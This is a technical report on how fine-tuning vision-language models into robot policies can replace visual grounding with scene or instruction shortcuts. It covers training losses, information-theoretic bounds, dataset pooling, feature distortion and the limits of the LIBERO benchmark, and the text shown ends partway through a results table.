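# How fine-tuning vision-language models for robot control can mix visual grounding with task-specific shortcuts

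## How a vision-language model is turned into a robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, a program that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually takes the form of imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, trace the term VLA to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that expressed robot movements as text. Most of the recent models they compare have between three and seven billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts.

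Researchers start from a VLM because its knowledge from the web should carry over to movement. As early anecdotal evidence for this, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) recall in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* that RT-2 could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift without any training examples of that task.

By late 2026 such policies could do much more. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that operates an espresso machine, folds laundry and peels vegetables without extra training for each task. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. Its predecessor, released in July, could already control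 whole humanoids (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports a trial of the new model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success, while a second model tracked the workflow. DeepMind did not say how many attempts this figure was based on. If the bins and containers stay in the same place, a high success rate does not show what determines where the policy reaches.

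Customers are also starting to fine-tune models themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers upload recordings from their own robots and get back a policy adapted to those recordings. How narrow the recordings are matters a lot for the rest of this report.

### What the vision-language model has learned

PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter VLM from Google, is a useful example because several much-studied robot policies are built on it. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (*PaliGemma*, 2024) built it by joining two existing networks with a thin connecting layer. One is an image encoder, which cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. The other is Gemma, a language model with about two billion parameters. At the lowest resolution, a picture becomes 256 tokens, each of which is one slot in the sequence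 the language model processes. The words of the question follow as more tokens, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

Inside the language model, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens through attention, and training determines how the mixture is weighted. In PaliGemma, the image tokens and the words of the question can attend to each other, so the numbers that represent an image patch can change depending on the question.

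Beyer and colleagues then trained the whole network on a billion examples of mixed tasks, including captioning and reading printed text. In the detection task, the prompt is "detect" followed by the name of an object, and the correct answer is the object's position, written in special location tokens that divide the picture's height and width into 1,024 steps each. In a related task, the model gives the object's outline.

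These tasks directly train visual grounding, which means linking a phrase to the object it names in the current image. Suppose two training pictures both show butter, at the left edge in one and in the middle in the other. The prompt is the same, but the correct answers differ. A model that always gave butter's most common position would be wrong on most pictures, so it can keep its error low over a large collection only by using the image.

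### From PaliGemma to π0

π0 is the robot policy that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, made out of PaliGemma at Physical Intelligence. Its construction set the pattern for many later models.

The first step in building π0 is to copy PaliGemma's image encoder and language model with their weights unchanged. These copied parts are called the backbone. The backbone receives an image from each of the robot's two or three cameras, along with the text of the instruction, and up to this point the network processes images and text as it did in PaliGemma.

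PaliGemma has no built-in way to take in the arm's joint angles or produce movements. Black and colleagues add a layer that converts the joint angles into a token. To produce movements, they add an action expert, which is a second, smaller set of transformer weights with about 300 million parameters, and small layers that carry actions into and out of it. The initialisation is partial because the weights that process images and text are already trained on web data, while all of the new parts start from random numbers. The new parts make up about 9% of π0's 3.3 billion parameters, but every movement of the arm has to pass through them.

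*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that π0 disconnects the layers PaliGemma used to write text, so it can no longer produce any. Getting text out of it required transplanting π0's backbone weights into an ordinary copy of PaliGemma that still had its text output. Researchers can't ask π0 itself where the butter is, which is one reason it is hard to find out what knowledge the model retains.

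The backbone and the action expert interact only in the attention layers. Black and colleagues arrange the tokens in blocks, with the images and instruction first, then the joint angles, then the actions. Each token can attend only to its own block and earlier ones. They chose this order so that the backbone would receive only the kinds of input used in its web training. The successor model, described in *π0.5* (2025), keeps this arrangement, so information flows only from the backbone to the action expert.

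In this design, the word "butter" can influence the arm by two routes. The image tokens can take in the word and mark the patches where butter appears, and the action tokens can then read those patches. The action tokens can also attend to the word directly, without using the image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the first route the grounding pathway and the second the direct pathway. The architecture allows both from the start, and because the action expert starts with random weights, training alone determines how much it relies on each.

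The other consequence is that errors in predicted movements change the backbone during training. When a predicted movement is wrong, the training procedure computes a gradient, which gives the small change to each weight that would reduce the error. In π0, this gradient passes backward from the action expert through the attention layers and alters the backbone's copied weights. Early in training, the expert is still close to random, and the gradients passing through it could damage what the backbone has already learned. Beyer and colleagues faced a similar hazard when they first joined PaliGemma's image encoder to its language model. They raised the encoder's learning rate slowly so that a language model not yet adapted to images would not damage it.

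*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that freezing the backbone and training only the new parts is inadequate, because features learned from web data alone are too poor a basis for control. The paper proposes knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's gradient from reaching the backbone and uses a different training signal to teach the backbone about movement. π0.7 uses this method, with a four-billion-parameter backbone from the Gemma 3 family and an 860-million-parameter action expert.

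Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise that uses less memory. It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA and training changes only B and A. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 32, B and A together hold about 131,000, roughly 3% as many. LoRA also limits the form that a change to the layer can take, but the layer still behaves differently after training, and training still reduces the same error.

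π0's training had two phases. The first used over 10,000 hours of robot data, which included 68 broad tasks on seven kinds of robot from the company's own collection. The second specialised the model on anything from five hours of recordings to more than a hundred. To see what the VLM contributed, Black and colleagues also trained a policy without one, π0-small, and it followed instructions markedly less well. They concede that the comparison is not clean, because π0-small has only 470 million parameters and a large model is hard to train without a pretrained start. It is still fair evidence that something useful survives the conversion, at least on the company's own varied data.

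### What the training loss rewards

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. VLAs commonly use one of two, depending on how they represent movement.

RT-2 and many of its successors turn movement into tokens. They divide the range of each quantity (say, how far the hand moves forward) into bins and give every bin a token. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, produces seven tokens per time step: three for the hand's shift in space, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Most of these models need no action expert, since the language model's own output layer can do the work. As Stulp and colleagues put it, tokens that used to stand for pieces of English acquire a new meaning as actions. The loss is the one that trained the language model in the first place, next-token prediction:

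L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | o, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here o is the observation (the images, the instruction and the joint angles), and yⱼ is the j-th token of the movement the human demonstrated. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to these tokens.

Modern policies predict a whole chunk of future actions at once. At one token per dimension per time step, fifty time steps for a seven-dimensional arm take 350 tokens. FAST first compresses the chunk, in a way similar to image compression, but the model must still generate the tokens one at a time. Driess and colleagues report that this takes about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement on a consumer graphics card. π0, which uses an action expert, needs 73 milliseconds per chunk on the same card, and this difference largely explains why action experts are popular.

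π0's loss is called flow matching, and it works with continuous numbers. Let A be the demonstrated chunk, 50 steps long. Training draws a chunk of pure random noise, ε, and a mixing level τ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The action expert receives this blend together with the observation and has to predict the direction from the noise to the real movement:

L = E ‖v(A_τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

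where v is the network's prediction and E stands for the average over demonstrations, noise and mixing levels. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions.) To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the predicted direction. If the prediction were perfect, the ten steps would add up to A − ε and the noise would end up as A.

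At τ = 0, the input chunk is pure noise. The best prediction is the average demonstrated chunk for that observation, minus the noise, so any information about where to reach must come from o. As τ grows, the partly denoised chunk itself reveals more about the destination. Black and colleagues train more often at the noisy end because, they reason, an observation greatly narrows down the right action, which makes the average action hard to predict.

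In both formulas, the observation is only an input, and the target is always the demonstrated action. Neither has a term for the position of the butter, as PaliGemma's "detect" task did. If locating the butter is the only way to predict the movement, either loss will train the network to locate it. If some other cue predicts the movement equally well, a policy that uses that cue gets the same score. The training objective of π0.7 also has this form, with a richer prompt in place of the bare instruction. Some developers mix image-and-text data into the robot training, which is called co-training and can preserve a detection task. But the loss on that data scores only what the model writes about an image, not where it moves the arm.

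### The butter in its usual place

Suppose a team records fifty demonstrations of "put the butter in the basket". They lay out the table the same way each time, with the butter at spot A and a carton of milk at spot B. They also record demonstrations of "put the milk in the basket" on a second table with other things around it, where the milk is always at spot C. They then train a policy on both sets until it imitates the demonstrations almost perfectly.

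The policy may have learned, as intended, to find the object that matches the word "butter" in the picture and reach for it. It may instead have learned to recognise the first table and reach for spot A, because that is what people do at this table. In that case, it could ignore the instruction. Another possibility is that it has learned that "butter" goes with spot A and "milk" with spot C, and uses the camera only to steer the hand and close the gripper.

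In all fifty demonstrations the butter is at A, so all three policies send the arm to A. They predict the same movements and have the same loss under either formula. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish them, and neither would a test on the same tables, where all three get perfect scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that in real training data, too, finding the named object and recalling its usual position lead to the same reach as long as objects stay in their usual positions.

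The second and third policies rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data but stop doing so when conditions change. The second policy uses a scene shortcut, performing the task that usually goes with the scene, whatever the instruction. The third uses an instruction shortcut, moving the arm to where the object named in the instruction was during training.

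Distinguishing the three policies requires a change that the training data never contained. Swapping the butter and the milk separates only the first policy, which goes to B. The other two both go to A, one because of what is on the table and the other because of the word in the instruction. Asking for a different object while leaving the table unchanged separates those two.

| Policy | As in training: "butter" | Butter and milk swapped: "butter" | Nothing moved: "milk" |
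|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the named object | A | B | B |
| Scene shortcut | A | A | A |
| Instruction shortcut | A | A | C |

In the last column, the third policy reaches for C because the milk stood there in the other demonstrations, even though C may be empty on this table. Zhang and colleagues use these two changes to classify real VLAs on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The objects in their tests include butter.

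The two shortcuts depend on different gaps in the data. A scene shortcut works only as long as each scene comes with a single task. If the team had also recorded people fetching the milk from the first table, looking at the table would no longer be enough to predict the movement. An instruction shortcut works as long as each object is always in the same place when it is requested. The milk also stands at B in fifty recordings, but the shortcut still works because nobody asks for the milk in those recordings. A dataset can therefore show objects in many positions without preventing this shortcut.

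Real policies probably mix these three. A network can respond to the scene, the word and the object's position all at once, in proportions that vary with the situation. The butter's position also varies slightly between demonstrations, but this may not be enough to teach grounding, because a policy could recall roughly where to go and use vision only for the last correction. Zhang and colleagues suggest something like this for the VLAs they studied, in which nearby visual feedback may refine a reach without redirecting it. Such a policy would still reach the butter if it moved by two centimetres, but not if it moved by thirty.

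### Lost and overridden grounding

In the second column of the table, the butter is now at B and the instruction is to get the butter, but the arm goes to A. Given the same picture, PaliGemma could presumably have pointed to B. There are two quite different explanations for this discrepancy.

One possibility is lost grounding, in which the gradients from action training have changed the backbone so much that it no longer locates butter from its name. Fine-tuning did not prevent this because the butter was always at A, so the policy could reduce the loss without that ability. The policy now relies on its shortcut because it has no other way to find the butter.

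The other is overridden grounding, in which the backbone still locates the butter at B but something else decides where the arm goes. In π0 and related models, the direct pathway from the word to the action tokens is an obvious candidate. Zhang and colleagues divide this case further, according to whether the action expert ignores the location or the location does pull the arm towards B but is outweighed. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful here because the backbone still represents the butter's location in either case.

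Lost grounding and a learned shortcut can produce the same behavior. In a real-robot example from Driess and colleagues, π0 is told to put a spoon in a bin but picks up a piece of trash. They presume that gradients from the untrained action expert interfered with the backbone, which would mean that the model lost grounding, or at least that its language understanding was damaged. This is plausible, and their training comparisons support it, but a robot that could locate the spoon and had a strong learned tendency to grab trash would have done the same thing.

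The difference between lost and overridden grounding matters most when repairing the policy. If grounding is lost, the backbone has to be protected during training or retrained afterwards, because changing how the action expert reads the backbone won't restore its ability to locate the butter. If grounding is overridden, the arm may still go to spot A even when the backbone is perfectly protected, so the repair should target the link between what the network locates and what the arm does.

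## What theory says about why imitation training admits shortcuts

Researchers found a version of the butter problem before anyone controlled robots with language models. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two copies of a network that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One copy sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both imitate the recordings well, but the copy that sees the dashboard drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking has started.

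The extra information hurts because the driver's last action affects both what the camera shows now and what the driver does next. In recordings of the expert, any visible trace of that action is therefore a good predictor of the next one. This correlation breaks when the policy drives, because its own actions then produce the traces.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by printing the previous action as a small symbol on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy given the symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which giving the network the car's past positions improved its predictions of the human's actions but nearly doubled its collisions, from an average of 3.38 to 6.49.

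Their remedy is to intervene, for instance by switching the brake light on or off and watching whether the expert brakes. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy can predict the expert's response to such changes only if it has identified the true causes of the expert's actions. The equivalent for the robot would be to move the butter and watch where a person reaches. The policy's own driving soon breaks the brake-light correlation, whereas the butter stays at spot A until somebody moves it, so a robot with that shortcut could work without trouble for months.

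*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account, illustrated with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position.

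On their account, a shortcut requires both an opportunity in the data and a learner biased towards using it. This inductive bias comes from the combination of architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the corners as a shortcut. That solution is not available for a robot policy, because it has to output locations.

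### How little the instruction can add

Two papers use entropy to work out how large the opportunity is for a scene shortcut: *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the BayesVLA policy, and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026). H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and H(X | Y) is the average number still needed once Y is known.

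Under the next-token loss, the lowest average loss that any policy can reach equals the entropy of the action given what the policy sees. That is H(action | image, instruction) for a policy that uses everything and H(action | image) for one that ignores the instruction. The difference between them is the information that the action and the instruction share once the image is known. Shared information is symmetric, so the same quantity can start from the instruction:

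H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) = H(instruction | image) − H(instruction | image, action)

The last term cannot be negative, because instructions come from a list of distinct sentences. Dropping it gives the bound:

cost of ignoring the instruction ≤ H(instruction | image)

If 95% of the demonstrations in a scene share one instruction and the other 5% share a second one, the entropy of the instruction is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. A policy that doesn't use the instruction adds at most this much to its loss per prediction. If the remaining 5% divide evenly among five instructions, the limit rises to about 0.40 bits. In the butter example, the limit is zero because each table has a single task.

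The bound applies directly to models that output action tokens. Flow matching uses squared error, and no fixed factor converts between squared error and bits. But if the image completely determines the instruction, a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing either loss, because the image alone provides the same information as the image and instruction together.

Xu and colleagues expect H(instruction | image) to be small in most robot datasets because a recording contains many frames but only one instruction. But it is small only if a typical frame reveals the task, which the number of frames doesn't establish. If people perform ten tasks equally often at one table, an image from before the arm moves leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction. Most of that uncertainty is gone once the arm is halfway to the stove. If it lasts for only the first tenth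 of each recording, the average over all frames is only 0.33 bits. As in the brake-light example, the arm's position results from earlier actions and predicts later ones. A policy without language input could match the demonstrated actions in nine tenths of the frames and still start towards the wrong object.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone to test how well it would perform without instructions. The table compares its success rates with those of an ordinary policy. RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks, and the other rows are parts of LIBERO.

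| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long parts, each scene goes with one task, so a high score on them isn't evidence that a policy uses its instructions. The ten tasks in LIBERO Goal share a scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one of them at random.

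These results show that a scene shortcut is available, but not that the trained model must rely on it. The bound limits how much the instruction can lower the training loss. When that reduction is zero, a policy that finds the named object has exactly the same loss as one that ignores the instruction. The bound therefore doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the shortcut causes the trained model to become a vision-only policy, or Lian and colleagues' claim that training cannot teach the model any link between instruction and action beyond what the image already carries.

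One of Lian and colleagues' own experiments also suggests that ordinary training does not always produce a vision-only policy. On two collections of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the policy without instructions reached a loss of 0.13 and the ordinary policy reached 0.08. The first loss is about 60% higher, although they call the two comparable, so the instructions carried useful information. In SimplerEnv, a simulated test that looks quite different from the recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded. An ordinary policy of the same design, trained on the same two collections, scored 55.2%. If it had stopped using language, it should have failed too.

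A later step in the BayesVLA argument is also wrong in general. Xu and colleagues claim that the instruction adds no more information when the policy sees a network's summary of the image than when it sees the image itself. But the instruction adds more if the summary leaves out which table is in view. With the butter and milk tables, it adds one bit to such a summary and none to the full image. This mistake may not hurt their method, since a summary that leaves out the scene would force the policy to use the instruction.

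### The mirror image for object positions

Neither paper gives a bound for the instruction shortcut, but the same reasoning extends to it. Divide what the policy sees into the position of the named object, the instruction and everything else, which can be called the surroundings. Then:

cost of ignoring the position ≤ H(position | instruction, surroundings) ≤ H(position | instruction)

Position here must mean a cell on a grid, say five centimetres wide, because the entropy of an exact position can be negative, and the argument would then fail. Rounding to a cell also leaves room for the small visual corrections that a policy with this shortcut may still make.

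If the butter is always in the same cell when someone asks for it, a policy can ignore the cell without increasing its imitation loss. If the butter is there 95% of the time and in one other cell the rest of the time, ignoring the cell increases the loss by at most 0.29 bits. With four equally common cells, the limit is 2 bits.

The two bounds can differ widely on the same data. In LIBERO Goal, the opening image doesn't determine the task, so a policy needs the instruction. But the objects keep the same arrangement across tasks, so each instruction corresponds to a nearly fixed location. The 97.4% in the table therefore shows that the policy uses language, but not that it finds the named object in the image, because a policy that had memorized a location for each instruction would score as well.

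The middle term of the bound matters too. Suppose the butter stands at A on one table and at D on another, and people ask for it equally often on both. The word "butter" then leaves one bit of uncertainty about the position, but the word and the table together leave none. A policy could infer the position from these two cues without locating the butter. For grounding to help, a dataset has to vary the object's position while both the instruction and the surroundings stay the same.

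### From cheap to chosen

A small loss gap means that relying on the shortcut adds little to the loss. It doesn't explain why a network would learn the shortcut rather than the intended rule. The explanation usually proposed is a bias towards simple features.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) takes two terms from Hermann and colleagues. A feature's predictivity is the fraction of examples in which it gives the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. Researchers disagree about how to measure availability. In the fifty butter recordings, the remembered place and the visible butter are both perfectly predictive, so they can differ only in availability.

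*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case that Shah and colleagues built in 2020. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gave the answer. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed this. The 2026 work focuses on the strongest components of what the network learns and finds networks that do use the photograph, so the bias can be avoided.

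One explanation is gradient starvation. Once one feature predicts the answer, little error remains to drive the network to learn others. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), the original analysis proves that strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to another. That analysis doesn't directly show the gradients shrinking during training. The same review notes that networks can rely on the simpler feature even when it predicts less well.

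Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this tendency into a quantitative prediction. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the number needed to correct the rule's predictions on each of N examples. A complicated rule that predicts better wins only when

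N × (loss gap per example) > extra bits needed to describe the complicated rule

To illustrate the bounds above, suppose that finding the named object takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the scene shortcut. With a gap of 0.29 bits per example, training would need about 35,000 independent examples to favor finding the object over the shortcut. If the gap were zero, no number of examples would be enough. Frames from a single demonstration are far from independent, so fifty demonstrations provide far fewer independent examples than frames.

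Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule by how much data a network needs to learn it. To test the theory, they trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above five, with the digit's colour as a simple but less reliable cue. The amount of data at which the networks switched features correlated closely with the prediction (0.976 across all the settings they tried). In some settings they also added a watermark that was hard to learn but predicted the answer better than the digit did, and more data shifted the networks from the digit towards the watermark. Collecting more recordings can therefore make a policy less robust if the recordings contain a cue that is hard to learn but highly predictive.

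These networks started from random weights, so the result is hard to apply to a VLA. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complicated rules, because the network already contains part of them. PaliGemma can already locate butter, so a policy built on it might need very little additional description to use that ability. But the action expert has to learn from scratch how to read the location from the backbone's features, and a rule that maps the word to a memorized location may be just as short. Neither length is known for a real VLA.

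The usual bias towards simple solutions also depends partly on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two idealised training methods on simple linear networks. Ordinary gradient descent, started from small weights, learns the components of the data one after another, largest first. Spectral gradient descent, an idealisation of the newer optimiser Muon, learns them all at the same speed. Robot policies such as π0 commonly use a third optimiser, AdamW, which neither result covers.

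### Shortcuts from pooled datasets

Developers often combine recordings from many laboratories, which can create a correlation that no single laboratory's data contains. For example, one laboratory might always film from the left with the target object at A, while another always films from the right with the target at B. Viewpoint and position are constant within each set, so they cannot be correlated there, but the viewpoint perfectly predicts the position in the combined set.

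Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, analyse this situation for two sub-datasets of equal weight. Each has a factor that matters for the task, such as the target's position, and one that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, the two factors are independent. To measure the correlation in the combined data, they use normalised mutual information:

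Ī = 2 × I(position; viewpoint) / [H(position) + H(viewpoint)]

It is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Their Proposition 3.1 covers sub-datasets that share no positions and no viewpoints. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing else about the position, so the factors share exactly 1 bit. The entropy of each factor is its average entropy within the sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for the choice between them. Putting these into the definition gives

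Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies inside the sub-datasets, two for position and two for viewpoint.

If each laboratory uses one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each uses four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3. The unnormalised information is still 1 bit, and the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory with certainty. Xing and colleagues take the fall in Ī to mean that diversity weakens the false correlation, but the shortcut has become less useful only because each laboratory now has four possible positions.

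That improvement comes entirely from varying the positions, which you can't see from the formula because it adds all the entropies together. In the last row below, each laboratory has one position, and all the variety is in the viewpoints.

| In each sub-dataset | C | Ī | Shared information | Uncertainty about position, given viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 position, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
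| 4 positions, 4 viewpoints | 8 | 1/3 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 position, 16 viewpoints | 8 | 1/3 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With sixteen viewpoints, Ī is as low as in the row above, but the viewpoint still determines the position perfectly, and using the shortcut carries no penalty. More viewpoints may make the shortcut harder to learn, which would be a change in availability. Xing and colleagues' experiments are relevant to that possibility, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

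Proposition 3.2 deals with sub-datasets that overlap. Let S be the total probability of the values that appear in both, added up over both factors and both sub-datasets, so that S runs from 0 to 4. The proposition is

Ī ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

Factors can remain correlated even when the sub-datasets contain all the same values. The limit is therefore false as stated, because in that case S is 4 and the limit is zero. Suppose that both laboratories use positions A and B and viewpoints left and right. The first uses A 90% of the time and, independently, films from the left 90% of the time. The second does each 10% of the time. The combined data contain A with left in 41% of recordings, B with right in 41%, and each of the other two pairs in 9%. The factors share about 0.32 bits of information, and Ī is also 0.32. A policy that guessed the position from the viewpoint would be right 82% of the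 time.

The problem is in the appendix, where the proof sets the contribution of every shared value to zero. That step works if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets, but the proposition doesn't state this assumption. With that assumption added, the result is sound and still useful. For anyone collecting data, it means that the sub-datasets have to include the same objects or viewpoints at similar frequencies.

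Real collections are often closer to the case without overlap. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings, and found that only 165 of its 182,158 tasks were shared between sub-datasets. Independence can also fail within a sub-dataset. In one, the background changed over time as people moved about, and the recorded task changed too. Such a sub-dataset behaves like several smaller ones. If the pool has m equally large parts with nothing in common, the shared information rises from 1 bit for two parts to log₂ m bits.

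A policy might learn the viewpoint before the instruction because the viewpoint produces larger gradients at the start of training. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first gradient for each factor is proportional to its covariance with the action. If the viewpoints of the two sub-datasets are three times as far apart, that gradient is roughly three times as large. In Open X-Embodiment, images from different sub-datasets lie further apart than their instructions do, so a policy should learn visual cues faster at first. This argument covers only the first step of training and depends on how the inputs are scaled, which real networks adjust internally, so it is only a plausible guess about VLAs.

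### How a random output layer distorts good features

All these arguments could hold in a policy whose backbone still locates the butter perfectly. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study how fine-tuning changes the pretrained part itself. They analyse a model with two linear layers:

prediction = hᵀFx

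Here x is the input, F is a matrix of pretrained features, and h is a new output layer, or head, that usually starts from random numbers. The loss is the squared error. For a training example with error e (the prediction minus the correct answer), the gradient for the features is

2e · h xᵀ

A step along this gradient changes the features of another input z in proportion to xᵀz, the overlap between z and the training input x. If z is orthogonal to every training input, its features never change. The features of the training inputs move along h. When h is random, this direction is arbitrary, and the features may move far because a random head makes large errors.

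A small example shows the damage. Let the correct answer be the sum of two input numbers, and let the pretrained feature already compute that sum, so that F = (1, 1) and the correct head is h = 1. The training data contain only the input (1, 0). If the head starts at 0 and both layers train in very small steps, they end at about F = (1.27, 1) and h = 0.79. The model is then exactly right on the training input, since 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1, but it gives 0.79 for the unseen input (0, 1), where the correct answer is also 1. If the head starts at 2, it ends at about 1.82, which is also the model's answer for the unseen input. Freezing F and training only the head gives the right answer for both inputs.

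Kumar and colleagues prove that when the training inputs leave some directions uncovered and the pretrained features are good enough, the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a fixed positive amount throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't remove it. That amount depends on how far the initial head is from the ideal one, which suggests training the head alone first and then the whole network. Across ten tests of image classifiers on unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, training only the head 66.2%, and training the head first and then everything 68.9%. On familiar images, full fine-tuning did better than training only the head, 85.1% to 82.9%.

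A VLA resembles this model in that its action expert is a large, randomly initialised head on top of good features. But the linear model leaves out non-linear activations, different learning rates for different layers and explicit regularisation, all of which Kumar and colleagues list as open problems. In a non-linear network, training on some images can change the features of any other image, because all inputs share weights in more complicated ways. Kumar and colleagues observed this in one test, where fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a much smaller difference than the linear theory would suggest.

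The result also depends on the quality of the pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar images than training only the head (71% versus 66%). This may partly apply to robot control, since Driess and colleagues found that the features of a frozen VLM weren't good enough for it. The theory also assumes that the linear head receives the input only through F. It therefore doesn't cover π0's direct pathway from words to actions, and can't predict when a policy would use it.

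Feature distortion is also an imperfect account of lost grounding, because the linear model leaves the features for unseen directions intact. The error arises because the head adapts to the features that changed and then produces wrong outputs from those that didn't. A backbone could therefore still represent the butter at B while the action expert uses that information incorrectly. The backbone would lose the location altogether only if the changes spread to unfamiliar inputs, which can happen in non-linear networks but isn't covered by this theorem.

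In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) link distortion to the scene shortcut. They argue that a randomly initialized action expert, trained on recordings in which the image reveals the task, first learns to rely on the image, and that this reliance makes its gradients harmful to the backbone. In their tests, first training the action expert on images and movements, without instructions, raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%, even though the backbone was trained along with the expert afterwards in both cases. This result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' view that a good starting point for the new parts is important. It fits less well with the idea that training always settles on the easiest rule, because the first stage teaches the same vision-only policy that a scene shortcut would produce. In this test, though, the objects, layouts and requests varied at random, so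 the image did not reveal the task and training favored using the instruction.

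## Tests that move objects or change the instruction

Unlike the APT test, most evaluations of VLAs do not vary layouts and requests at random. The usual one is LIBERO, which has four parts with ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot picks up a black bowl from a place described in the instruction, such as next to the plate, and puts it on the plate. In Object, it puts a grocery item in a basket. The Goal tasks all share one scene, and the Long tasks have several steps. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on about fifty demonstrations of each task and then test it on the same tasks. Scores are now close to 100%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% for its own policy and 98.6% for the best published result.

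### What a high LIBERO score leaves open

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. They conclude that scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation. The test design doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a policy that finds the named object would get the same score.

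Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, calculate how much uncertainty about the task remains once the scene is known. The average over LIBERO's four parts is 0.88 bits. Almost all of that comes from Goal, whose ten tasks are a quarter of the total and contribute ¼ × log₂ 10, or about 0.83 bits. The objects in Goal hardly move, though, so a policy with the instruction shortcut could score close to 100% on all four parts.

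Removing the instruction when testing a trained policy shows how well it can perform using the scene alone. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, in *When Vision Overrides Language*. The table gives the models' success rates.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
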